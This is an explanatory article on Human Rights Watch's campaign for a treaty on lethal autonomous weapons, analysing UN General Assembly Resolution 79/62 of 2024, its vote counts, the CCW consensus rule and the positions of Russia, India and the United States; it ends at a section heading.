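# Human Rights Watch and the 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons

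## What was Human Rights Watch asking for before the 2024 vote?

Human Rights Watch, an international non-governmental organisation that documents abuses and campaigns for limits on weapons, wanted states to start negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets based on sensor data, without further human input. On 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62 on these systems, but agreed only to two days of informal talks in New York in 2025. In *Killer Robots* (2024), a statement of 5 December, Human Rights Watch attributed this outcome to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States.

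### The weapons and the forums

A loitering munition is probably the easiest example to picture. A soldier launches it towards an area, where it circles while software checks data from its cameras or heat sensors against a stored target profile, such as the outline of a tank. When the software finds a match, many loitering munitions wait for an operator to decide whether to attack. One that dives and explodes without that decision is an autonomous weapons system. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a Human Rights Watch report written with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, likewise describes autonomous weapons systems in general as those where no operator reviews or approves the shot after activation.

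Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", which makes the category sound newer than it is. Missile-defence systems such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome have had some autonomy for years, though only against a few kinds of target and within a limited area. States have never agreed on whether such systems belong in the category, and several told the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, that certain defensive systems should be excluded. They also disagreed about whether the name should include "lethal" and whether a weapon needs artificial intelligence to qualify, according to Guterres's report to the General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

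Diplomats have had most of these arguments in Geneva, at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which have dealt with autonomous weapons since 2014. The treaty has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons through protocols, one of which bans lasers designed to blind. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work and adopts its reports by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects.

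All member states sit in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. No state has a veto, a point Human Rights Watch pressed on the Swedish government in *Sweden Should Oppose Killer Robots Before It's Too Late* (2025). But an Assembly resolution on disarmament does not bind states. In Resolution 79/62, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Assembly "calls upon", "invites" and "encourages" governments, and uses "decides" only for its own business, such as convening a meeting or putting an item on its agenda.

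The UN General Assembly can start a treaty by convening a meeting. In December 2016 it voted to hold a conference on prohibiting nuclear weapons, and by July 2017 the conference had adopted a treaty, which binds only the states that have joined it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wanted a similar negotiating mandate, a formal decision by states to start drafting.

### A campaign since 2012

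Human Rights Watch began working on autonomous weapons in 2012. That October it founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots) with six other non-governmental organisations, and in November it published *Losing Humanity*, its first report on the weapons, with the Harvard clinic. In those years it wanted an outright ban before any army had the weapons. Many experts then expected full autonomy in 20 to 30 years. Common Dreams (2012) reported a warning from Steve Goose, then director of the organisation's Arms Division, that countries would become harder to persuade as they invested more. By 2024 the coalition had more than 250 member organisations, and Human Rights Watch had published over two dozen reports.

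Mary Wareham coordinated the coalition from its founding until March 2021. She had worked on the campaign against landmines in the 1990s and later on the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to her Human Rights Watch staff profile, *Mary Wareham*, she is deputy director of the Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division, where she manages the Arms Program. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer, is the division's senior arms advisor and lectures at the Harvard clinic. According to her staff profile, *Bonnie Docherty*, she took part in the cluster munitions negotiations and gave legal advice to the campaign for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. States concluded the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear weapons treaties outside the CCW, which may help explain why the organisation did not see leaving Geneva as a drastic step.

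### The treaty it proposed

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch sent Guterres an outline of the treaty it wanted. The treaty would cover every weapon that uses sensor data to select and engage targets, but it would ban only some of them. States would accept a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban systems that by their nature lack such control and systems that target people, and they would regulate the rest so that users keep control of them in practice. Diplomats call this combination of bans and rules a two-tier approach.

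Much depends on "meaningful human control", the degree of human judgement over force that the law would require. For Human Rights Watch, this means that operators should understand how the system works, the system should behave predictably and reliably, and its use should be limited in time and space. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) adds that a user must be able to anticipate the effects of an attack well enough to judge it morally and legally, and to explain those effects afterwards. Neither document fixes a threshold, such as a maximum area or number of hours, which leaves the hardest drafting to the negotiators. Some of the governments that wrote to Guterres doubted that any single standard could work.

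Still, the outline is definite enough to apply to particular weapons. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles could stay in service if the crew understood it and could limit what it fired at. The treaty would ban a loitering munition whose operator could not foresee what it would hit. It would also ban a munition that homed in on human body heat, even if the operator had confined it to one field for ten minutes. Stop Killer Robots says that weapons aimed at people are unacceptable even under meaningful human control, because they reduce people to objects.

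The ban on targeting people seems to have had narrower support than the rest. In Guterres's summary, "many" states wanted to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control or cannot comply with the laws of war, while "several" wanted to prohibit weapons designed to target humans directly. As late as December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for revisiting the idea. It appeared on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war.

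Human Rights Watch's legal argument starts from two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The organisation argues that a machine would struggle with distinction because it cannot interpret subtle cues in people's behaviour, and with proportionality because weighing harm against advantage takes human judgement in each case as the situation changes. It expects police forces to use these weapons too. Policing falls under the stricter standard of human rights law, which allows force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and a machine cannot first persuade someone to put down a gun.

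Part of this is a forecast about technology, and some states made the opposite forecast. They told Guterres that autonomous weapons might be more precise, reduce harm to civilians, and avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. If they are right, the argument from distinction is much weaker.

Human Rights Watch would object on ethical grounds even to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. It argues that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes and treats its target as a set of data points. The organisation ties this argument to the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. How persuasive the argument is depends on whether one thinks the way a decision to kill is made matters apart from its result. Several governments thought the best answer to ethical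 concerns was to apply existing law properly.

Human Rights Watch also argues that autonomous weapons make it hard to hold anyone accountable for unlawful killings. Convicting an operator who could neither predict nor control what the weapon did would be legally difficult and arguably unfair, it says, and suits against manufacturers face obstacles of their own. "No accountability means no deterrence of future crimes, no retribution for victims," Docherty said in a 2015 press release quoted by Common Dreams (2015). Several states replied by citing command responsibility, under which commanders answer for all force under their command, whether a soldier or a machine applies it. That reply looks strong where the commander sent a weapon they knew was erratic, but it is much weaker where they had good reason to trust it.

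The organisation also insisted that the rules be legally binding. It dismissed voluntary codes of conduct, in particular the 2023 American political declaration on military artificial intelligence, as no restraint at all. A treaty would not bind states that stayed out, which could well include those with the largest weapons programmes. Human Rights Watch answers that treaties stigmatise weapons and so influence outsiders. Its closest precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned an emerging weapon in advance, though the organisation concedes that those lasers are a much narrower class.

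### The requests of 2024

The Assembly had passed Resolution 78/241, its first on the subject, on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The First Committee had approved the draft on 1 November, at a meeting covered in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The Assembly asked Guterres to collect the views of governments and others and report back in 2024, and put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda for its next session.

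On 3 January 2024, in another release headed *Killer Robots* (2024), Human Rights Watch urged the countries that had voted yes to promote treaty negotiations. Wareham, then its arms advocacy director, said they should move "without delay". The organisation complained about the lack of results in Geneva and praised the Assembly as a place where any member state could contribute, but it did not explicitly tell governments to negotiate elsewhere. The CCW's parties had just given their expert group up to 20 days of meetings across 2024 and 2025 to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding.

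By May, Human Rights Watch had given up on the CCW talks in Geneva. It told Guterres in a submission that the CCW "has run its course" and that negotiating a new instrument there was impossible. It recommended either a stand-alone process or one initiated by the General Assembly, and said such processes can produce strong treaties in 15 months or less. In its own submission, Stop Killer Robots asked more specifically for a negotiating mandate through the General Assembly "as soon as possible".

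Guterres released his report on 6 August. It covered the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations, according to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024). In his conclusions he repeated a call he had made with the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, in October 2023 for states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. The instrument should prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other types. This prohibition is narrower than the one Human Rights Watch proposed because it does not expressly cover every weapon that targets people, although Guterres added that autonomous targeting of humans was a moral line states must not cross. The 2026 deadline had no legal force, but the Geneva expert group was due to report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference that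 year.

Human Rights Watch responded on 26 August with *Killer Robots* (2024), arguing that states needed to open negotiations in a new forum to meet the deadline. It cited a count by Stop Killer Robots' research project, which found that 47 of the 58 government submissions supported some form of prohibitions or regulations.

Guterres's report is good evidence that many governments wanted new rules, but much weaker evidence that they wanted to move the talks out of Geneva. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* noted that many were frustrated with the expert group's lack of progress. Yet in Guterres's summary, "many" states considered that group the appropriate forum, and several feared that parallel talks would fragment the work. The idea that the Assembly might begin negotiations itself appears only as a view that "was expressed", which doesn't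 indicate wide support. Argentina, for example, had joined an Ibero-American communiqué calling for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument, but its own submission named the CCW as the appropriate place to discuss the matter. Guterres urged every state to take part in the Geneva group's work and suggested that states could hold informal consultations on his report, which is almost exactly what the Assembly ended up doing.

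The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), dated 18 October, lists Austria and 15 other states as sponsors of draft resolution L.77. The draft provided for consultations but contained no negotiating mandate. In its statement to the First Committee that month, Stop Killer Robots still called the draft "a positive step forward" and asked all states to vote for it. The coalition also said that the need to negotiate new law was more urgent than ever and that more than 120 states had called for negotiations.

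The coalition's long-term demand was a treaty, but for this resolution it wanted governments to vote yes to more talks. Isabelle Jones, writing for the coalition before the session opened, made both requests, asking governments to support all efforts to expand discussion and also to negotiate in a forum where nobody could block progress. The coalition also wanted the consultations to have a wider agenda than the Geneva talks, with room for ethics, human rights law, international criminal law and the use of these weapons outside armed conflict.

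## What did the 2024 resolution decide, and how did states vote?

In Resolution 79/62, the General Assembly decided only to hold two days of informal talks in New York and to put autonomous weapons on the provisional agenda of its next session. It also expressed concern about the weapons, restated some existing law, and referred governments back to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. The resolution passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States, which Human Rights Watch singled out as an opponent of a negotiating mandate, voted yes.

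### What the Assembly agreed to

A UN resolution begins with preambular paragraphs, which give background and reasons. Numbered operative paragraphs follow, in which the Assembly takes positions and makes decisions. Resolution 79/62 has 16 preambular paragraphs and 12 operative ones, and it mentions a treaty only in the preamble. In preambular paragraph 13, the Assembly notes Guterres's "repeated calls" for states to finish negotiating a legally binding instrument based on the two-tier model.

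States could support noting the call without agreeing with it. India voted to keep this paragraph when the First Committee voted on it separately, although India wanted the whole discussion to stay in Geneva and abstained on the resolution. Benjamin Perrin, a law professor, wrote in the American Society of International Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* that the resolution mentions a two-tier approach and that momentum towards a treaty seemed to be building. The resolution mentions that approach only as Guterres's view, which the Assembly did not adopt as its own.

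Campaigners got some of their concerns into the preamble. The Assembly affirmed that human rights law and international criminal law apply to autonomous weapons, and it named the risks of an arms race, of a lower threshold for conflict and of the weapons reaching non-state groups. It also included a point for governments that saw benefits in the technology, recognising in preambular paragraph 5 that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances". The Assembly stressed the role of humans in the use of force, but the text does not define the weapons or include the phrase "meaningful human control", on which Human Rights Watch had built its treaty proposal.

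Operative paragraphs 2 to 5 concern the talks in Geneva. In paragraph 2 the Assembly noted a broadly shared view that states should address the concerns "with utmost urgency", and added "in particular through" the Group of Governmental Experts. It then encouraged every UN member to take part in the group, as an observer if necessary, and to join the CCW. In paragraph 4 it called on the group to finish its work as soon as possible, preferably by the end of 2025, a target the CCW's parties had already set. In paragraph 5 it invited those parties to take Guterres's report into account.

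Paragraphs 7 to 11 cover the New York talks. The Assembly called them "open informal consultations" and gave them one subject, Guterres's report, including any points in it that the Geneva group had not yet discussed in detail. The talks were to proceed "in full complementarity" with the group and help it fulfil its mandate. The Assembly invited the group's chair to brief governments and asked for the talks to follow a meeting of the group if possible. It opened the talks to all member and observer states, international organisations, the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and industry.

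This was a real change for some governments. Article 36, a British member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, pointed out that many Caribbean and Pacific states are not parties to the CCW or have no mission in Geneva. Their diplomats in New York could now raise issues that the Geneva talks had largely left aside, such as the use of autonomous weapons by police. But the Assembly did not ask the participants for a report, recommendations or an agreed text. Anything further would need another resolution, which supporters could propose at the next session because paragraph 12 put autonomous weapons on its provisional agenda.

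### Why there was no negotiating mandate

Other campaigners gave much the same explanation as Human Rights Watch (2024), but did not name the states responsible. Isabelle Jones wrote in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few "highly-militarised states" had demanded changes and significantly reduced the resolution's scope. Article 36, in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), attributed the two-day limit to a concerted push by states that opposed discussions outside the CCW. It presumed these states feared a process in which they would have no veto.

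All three organisations had lobbied for a stronger result, so they were well placed to know what happened but also had reason to blame their opponents. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official in charge of disarmament and a key figure in the drafting, partly supports their account. He told the Arms Control Association's magazine that he regretted the two-day limit and the lack of a more explicit focus on regulation, so presumably Austria had wanted more on both points.

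Diplomats held the United Nations' *Briefing on the First Committee Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) in Geneva on 26 September. Austria and its co-sponsors submitted draft L.77 on 17 October, and 12 more states joined them later, according to the committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024). None of the Security Council's five permanent members was a sponsor. L.77 went to a vote without a revised version, although several other drafts that session had one. So the bargaining over the mandate and the length of the talks probably took place before 17 October, and the official record contains no stronger draft to compare with the final one.

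It is unclear whether any draft included a negotiating mandate. Kmentt's regrets were about the length and focus of the talks. Article 36 wrote that opponents had resisted "a more substantial stream of work" under the Assembly, which could mean a longer series of discussions. The sponsors may have proposed a mandate and dropped it, or they may have heard early on that it would meet resistance and never put it in a draft. Human Rights Watch's explanation could be true in either case.

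The best official evidence about the United States comes from the separate votes on individual paragraphs. Members can request these before the vote on a whole text, as Russia and Israel did for L.77, and the committee held 19. The United States voted yes in 18, including all five on the New York talks, and abstained only on preambular paragraph 13, which notes Guterres's calls for a binding instrument. The abstention fits the claim that the United States opposed treaty negotiations, but the votes don't show how hard its delegation pushed in private or whether its objections counted for more than those of other states.

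The United States also gave an explanation of vote, a short speech in which a delegation sets out its reading of a text or its reservations. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), an index kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists the speech as "on behalf of a group of states". At least nine other governments also explained their votes. The entry is evidence that the United States had allies on the matter, but it does not show that the United States had forced cuts in the draft, because the index records only speakers and results, not arguments.

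The campaigners' explanation is also incomplete. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so a few states could not have blocked a mandate by themselves. The sponsors could have put one to a vote and tried to pass it without the objectors' support, as supporters of the nuclear weapons ban did in 2016. They didn't, which suggests that they either wanted the military powers to take part or doubted they had a majority.

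Article 36 gives some support to both readings. It argued that a treaty would be effective only if states with military interests in these weapons took part. It also acknowledged that governments ranged "from the cautious to the extremely resistant" about taking any discussion outside the CCW. According to Guterres's report, many states had also told him that the Geneva group was the right forum. American opposition probably mattered, but reluctance to open negotiations in New York seems to have extended well beyond a few military powers.

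### Why an opponent of a mandate could vote yes

A government that opposed treaty negotiations gave up very little by supporting this text. It accepted two days of talks that would bind nobody and produce no agreed document. It could point to four operative paragraphs that favoured the Geneva group, where it could still block any decision. Jones acknowledged that the sponsors had made a considerable effort to have the resolution support the group's existing mandate. If the government had voted no, it would have joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea.

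The separate votes also let delegations object to one part of the draft while supporting the rest. In the committee, Canada and South Korea abstained on preambular paragraph 13 and on all five paragraphs about the New York talks, then voted for the draft as a whole. Poland voted against all six paragraphs but abstained on the whole draft. The 166 yes votes therefore can't all be counted as support for a treaty, or even as enthusiasm for talks in New York.

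No state asked for a separate vote on operative paragraphs 3 to 5, as the list in the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* shows. The Assembly kept paragraph 2, which refers to the Geneva group, by 150 votes to none, with 9 abstentions. The operative paragraphs that states accepted most widely were thus largely the ones that sent them back to the CCW.

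### Was it a record?

The First Committee approved the draft on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Austria's representative, who introduced it for the sponsors, said it built on the previous year's text and responded to Guterres's report, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it then and again in the General Assembly on 2 December.

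Six of the 15 states that abstained in the Assembly are in eastern Europe: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. The others were China, India, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, Fiji and Nicaragua. Article 36 suggested that fear of armed conflict and a wish to keep military options open might explain the geographical pattern of some abstentions, while others reflected an older resistance to limits on weapons. The first explanation is plausible for the countries nearest the war in Ukraine, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Finland, which borders Russia, voted yes, and Norway and Moldova sponsored the draft.

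The yes total rose by five between the committee vote and the Assembly vote. Botswana, the Central African Republic, the Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Grenada and Seychelles had not voted on the whole draft in the committee and voted yes in the Assembly. Nicaragua also had not voted on it in the committee, and abstained in the Assembly. Fiji switched from yes to an abstention. Its earlier yes was unusual because it had abstained on every paragraph put to a separate vote.

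Human Rights Watch said a "record number" of countries voted in favour, comparing the 166 yes votes with the Assembly's 152 in December 2023. The committee had also voted in 2023, by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Computer Weekly. The table below shows all four votes, counting abstentions as votes cast.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% |
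| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 91% |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91% |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 90% |

The claim is literally true, since 166 is the highest yes vote of the four. But it was a record among only two resolutions, and it owed a lot to turnout. In December 2023, 167 states took part in the Assembly's vote, and a year later 184 did. The committee makes for a cleaner comparison because 177 states voted there in both years. Yes votes fell by three, no votes fell by two and abstentions rose by five. (In November 2025 the committee's yes vote was lower again, at 156, according to Jones.)

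By these figures, support was wide and roughly steady, which doesn't really fit Wareham's description of it as "growing". Majorities of this size are also fairly common on such subjects. In the same session, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on artificial intelligence in the military by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions (about 96% in favour).

### The vote on paragraph 9

Support looks weaker in the separate vote on operative paragraph 9, which set the place and length of the New York talks and opened them to civil society. The Assembly kept the paragraph by 134 votes to 3, with 21 abstentions. That is about 85% of votes cast, against 90% for the whole resolution. The paragraph received 32 fewer votes in favor than the resolution's 166, but this does not mean that 32 supporters objected to the talks, since only 24 states voted against the paragraph or abstained.

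The paragraph received fewer yes votes than the whole text mainly because 26 fewer states voted on it. No votes and abstentions together rose only from 18 on the whole text to 24 on the paragraph.

At the earlier committee stage, 161 states voted for the whole draft and 131 for paragraph 9, according to the committee's report, which names the states in each vote. Of the 161 states that supported the draft, 130 also voted for the paragraph, 8 abstained on it, 23 cast no vote on it, and none voted against it. Nicaragua voted for the paragraph but not for the whole draft.

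The eight states that abstained were Canada, Czechia, Fiji, Italy, Singapore, Slovenia, South Africa and South Korea. Italy and Slovenia nevertheless voted for paragraph 7, in which the Assembly decided to hold talks in New York, so their concern was perhaps with the arrangements in paragraph 9.

Of the 23 states that cast no vote, 20 took part in none of the separate votes on this draft. They were probably absent, since many were small delegations, such as those of Cabo Verde, Micronesia and Vanuatu, and the committee held nearly 50 recorded votes that day. Laos and Viet Nam seem different, because both voted on paragraphs 6 and 12 but on none of the five paragraphs about the New York talks. Even if they chose not to vote on those, about ten of the draft's 161 supporters withheld support from paragraph 9.

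### Human Rights Watch's reaction

In Human Rights Watch's statement of 5 December, Wareham said the vote showed a "strong appetite" for dealing with the loss of human control over force, and that states now had to move from discussing the problem to negotiating a treaty. The organisation welcomed what it called a new UN forum, open to every member state and to non-governmental organisations. It said governments could use the forum to give more attention to ethics, human rights law, the spread of the weapons and the danger of an arms race, which earlier discussions had overlooked.

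It openly acknowledged its main disappointment, the missing mandate, but did not mention that the "new forum" would last only two days. It also left out operative paragraphs 2 to 5. From paragraph 7, it quoted the words about considering Guterres's report and improving understanding of the issues, but skipped the passage between them, in which the Assembly required the talks to complement the Geneva group and support its mandate. Jones's article for the coalition, published a month earlier, had quoted that passage in full.

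The omission matters because the statement went on to criticise the CCW for a decade without a substantive outcome, which it blamed on the forum's reliance on consensus. In the resolution, which 166 states voted for, the Assembly praised the Geneva group's "ongoing and valuable work", asked it to hurry and urged more states to join in. The organisation was free to disagree with this decision, but someone who read only its statement could easily conclude that the Assembly had begun to move the issue out of Geneva.

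Wareham ended by urging governments to attend the New York talks "with the goal of adopting a legally binding treaty". The talks had no power to adopt anything, so a government pursuing that goal would have had to use them to gather support for a negotiating mandate, then propose the mandate in a later resolution.

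## Is the consensus rule the obstacle, and would another forum do better?

The consensus rule lets any CCW party block treaty negotiations, and a few states have done so. Another forum could remove that veto, but it couldn't make Russia or the United States join the resulting treaty. The case for leaving the CCW therefore depends largely on how useful a treaty would be without them.

### The argument against consensus

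Human Rights Watch argues that a treaty needs a forum where no single state can block it, because any one party can block a decision in the CCW. It wrote that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this power to block proposals to negotiate a binding instrument (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

Human Rights Watch made the argument at length in *An Agenda for Action*, a report it published with the Harvard clinic in November 2022. It added that consensus favours powerful states, because a small state that blocks a decision may alienate an ally it needs.

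It called consensus the main difficulty but named three others: the parties had no common purpose, they had set no deadlines, and some of them were trying to restrict the role of non-governmental organisations. The parties have since addressed the lack of deadlines, at least formally, by giving the expert group a mandate that ran out in 2026. Their lack of a common purpose is harder to fix, and a new voting rule would not give them one.

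### The Sixth Review Conference, December 2021

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021 to review the treaty and consider new protocols. The week before, the expert group had failed to agree on any recommendations about autonomous weapons. Austria called for urgent negotiations on prohibitions, and New Zealand and South Africa also wanted negotiations. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, spoke of an "urgent need" for a binding instrument.

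The conference instead told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group got ten days of meetings in 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, which described a week of "substantive content being stripped away". Switzerland and 15 other states argued in a joint statement that parties should invoke consensus "responsibly and seldom".

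Human Rights Watch describes this pattern, but some details are less certain than its account suggests. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. In its report a year later, it gave Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as examples of states that had opposed a binding protocol. Both lists may be right, but there is no voting record to check them against because states don't vote under the consensus rule.

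There was probably a majority for a treaty in 2021, but Human Rights Watch's phrase "vast majority" is also hard to verify. Stop Killer Robots counted 68 states that wanted a legal instrument. Even if all of them belonged to the CCW, they would have made up only a little over half of its roughly 126 parties. The Non-Aligned Movement's statement suggests a larger number, but India belongs to the movement, so not every member can have shared the urgency.

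### The informal meeting of November 2024

Eight days after the First Committee approved the resolution on autonomous weapons, the CCW's parties began their annual meeting in Geneva. They spent most of the first day debating whether to confirm their rules of procedure, which is normally a formality.

In *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Varella (2024) reported for Reaching Critical Will that Russia would confirm the rules only with new limits on non-governmental organisations. Each organisation could speak once, informally, after states had finished all their substantive business, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Austria, Germany, Japan, the United States and others refused. After several hours of closed consultations, the chair proposed continuing informally, without the UN's webcast, and nobody objected. Delegations then spent much of the last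 day arguing over how the final report should describe this. The previous year's meeting had also become informal, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*.

Speaking about autonomous weapons on 14 November, Wareham told the parties that progress at the CCW "is falling short" and that the time for voluntary measures had passed (Human Rights Watch, *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting*, 2024). She regretted that the expert group's informal consultations that year had separated parties from observers. She said governments did not need to confine discussion of ethics, human rights and proliferation to the CCW, and she warmly welcomed the coming talks in New York. She did not mention Russia or the consensus rule.

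The episode shows how easily one state can waste everyone's time, but it is weaker evidence of why there is no treaty. The dispute was about who could speak, and the United States opposed Russia on that. Consensus also kept Russia from imposing its limits, so Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and others were able to speak. The meeting still set the expert group's dates for 2025.

The expert group's March 2022 session is a better example of obstruction in the treaty talks themselves. Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions prevented its officials from travelling to Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch, the group lost two of its five days to procedure and spent the other three in closed informal sessions.

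### The ways around it

In its 2022 report, Human Rights Watch proposed either an independent process, in which willing governments organise their own negotiating conferences, or a conference under the General Assembly. It drew on three precedents, each of which followed a failure in a forum that worked by consensus. The table gives the report's membership figures for these precedents as of October 2022.

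| Treaty | Route | First step to adoption | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Independent, led by Canada | October 1996 to September 1997 | 164 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Independent, led by Norway | February 2007 to May 2008 | 110 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | General Assembly | December 2016 to July 2017 | 68 |

The landmine process began after CCW parties had only tightened their existing protocol on mines. Canada hosted 75 states that favoured a ban, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back and sign one by the end of 1997. Norway announced its process on cluster munitions on the last day of the CCW's 2006 review conference, where several states had opposed negotiating on these weapons.

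Both independent processes, on landmines and cluster munitions, allowed a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance, but neither needed a vote. Human Rights Watch thinks the possibility of a vote made delegations more willing to compromise. The entry conditions probably mattered at least as much. To take full part in the final landmine negotiations, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a ban treaty that year. Other states could only observe. The cluster munition talks had a similar condition. A process on autonomous weapons with the same design would let Russia observe but not object, and would ensure a common purpose by limiting full participation to states that already shared it.

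A General Assembly conference would normally be open to all member states without such a pledge. In 2016, 123 states voted to start negotiations on nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks. The conference adopted the treaty with one vote against and one abstention, so under consensus a single delegation could have blocked it. Human Rights Watch acknowledged one drawback of that conference, which settled the final text in meetings closed to non-governmental organisations and the ICRC.

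By 2026 campaigners had a third option, which didn't require leaving the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) asked states to adopt a negotiating mandate at the Review Conference in November. If consensus failed, it suggested using Article 8 of the Convention. One or more states would send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol, and he would ask all parties for their views. If a majority agreed (at least 65 of the 128), a negotiating conference open to every state would follow.

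By early September, 70 CCW parties supported a move to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The proposal looked achievable because 65 parties would have to agree. But a government can support negotiations in general and still dislike starting them over Russian and American objections. Staying silent would have the same effect as voting no, so the proposal would fail if six of the 70 supporters did not agree to it.

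The coalition also explained how to convene the conference but not how the conference would adopt a protocol. If it followed the CCW's usual practice of deciding by consensus, a state that had failed to stop the conference from opening could still block the protocol.

Human Rights Watch has changed its emphasis. It told Guterres in May 2024 that negotiating in the CCW was impossible, but in September 2026 it urged states to adopt a mandate there. Stop Killer Robots now considered the choice of forum "less important than starting the process itself".

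### The replies from Russia, India and the United States

Russia explained its vote against the resolution to the First Committee on 6 November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the CCW "the only optimal" platform because the expert group includes all the key states researching and using the technology, and because it balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. Russia accused the resolution's sponsors of trying to open a parallel track "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity". It said talks elsewhere could undermine the group's efforts to bring positions closer, and were unnecessary because states outside the CCW could already attend its meetings.

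The Russian delegation's last argument, which went beyond the choice of forum, was that international law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation. Russia also opposed "artificial" prohibitions and deadlines.

India also preferred Geneva. *India's Explanation of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024) says that the expert group was already covering the full range of concerns and that parallel mandates would duplicate effort and resources. India wanted the group to work towards common understandings first, particularly on how to define the weapons. It also objected to bringing in human rights law and international criminal law, which it considered outside the First Committee's subject matter.

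The United States had set out its position in a submission to Guterres earlier in 2024. It called the expert group a "uniquely suitable" forum and valued the military, technical and legal specialists that delegations bring to Geneva. It said efforts that left out interested states or did not work by consensus might lead to "fragmentation and divergent approaches". It agreed with Russia that existing humanitarian law supplies the framework. It also argued that new bans could harm civilians if they held back precise weapons and left armies using cruder ones.

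Unlike Russia, the United States wanted states to spell out how the law applies. With Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it had proposed draft articles that follow the two-tier model. They would prohibit systems that are designed to target civilians, whose attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or whose attacks would not be the responsibility of commanders and operators. That is far less than Human Rights Watch wanted, since armies could still build autonomous weapons that target soldiers. But the proposal suggests that the United States would accept some text negotiated in Geneva that Russia might not.

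The claim about membership is the strongest of these replies, and some supporters of a treaty accept it. Brazil told the November 2024 meeting that having all the major players in the room was an unequivocal advantage, but "not an absolute value" that could justify indefinite delay.

Russia's claim that the CCW is already inclusive is weak. Russia told the First Committee that all interested parties were welcome under the rules of procedure, but a week later it refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting unless they restricted civil society. It also cited principles that the expert group agreed on in 2019 to argue that the CCW is the only optimal forum. The relevant principle calls the CCW "an appropriate framework", and Human Rights Watch drew the opposite conclusion from it.

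The warning that parallel talks would damage the Geneva process has not come true so far. The expert group adopted a final report in September 2026, well after the New York consultations. But those consultations were a weak test because they involved only two days of informal discussion. A rival treaty negotiation would take much more of diplomats' time away from Geneva.

Fragmentation is a real possibility, and it has already happened with landmines. Most countries have joined the ban, but India stays outside it and follows the CCW's weaker protocol. The two sides disagree about whether this is worse than having the weaker protocol alone.

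### A treaty without the main military powers

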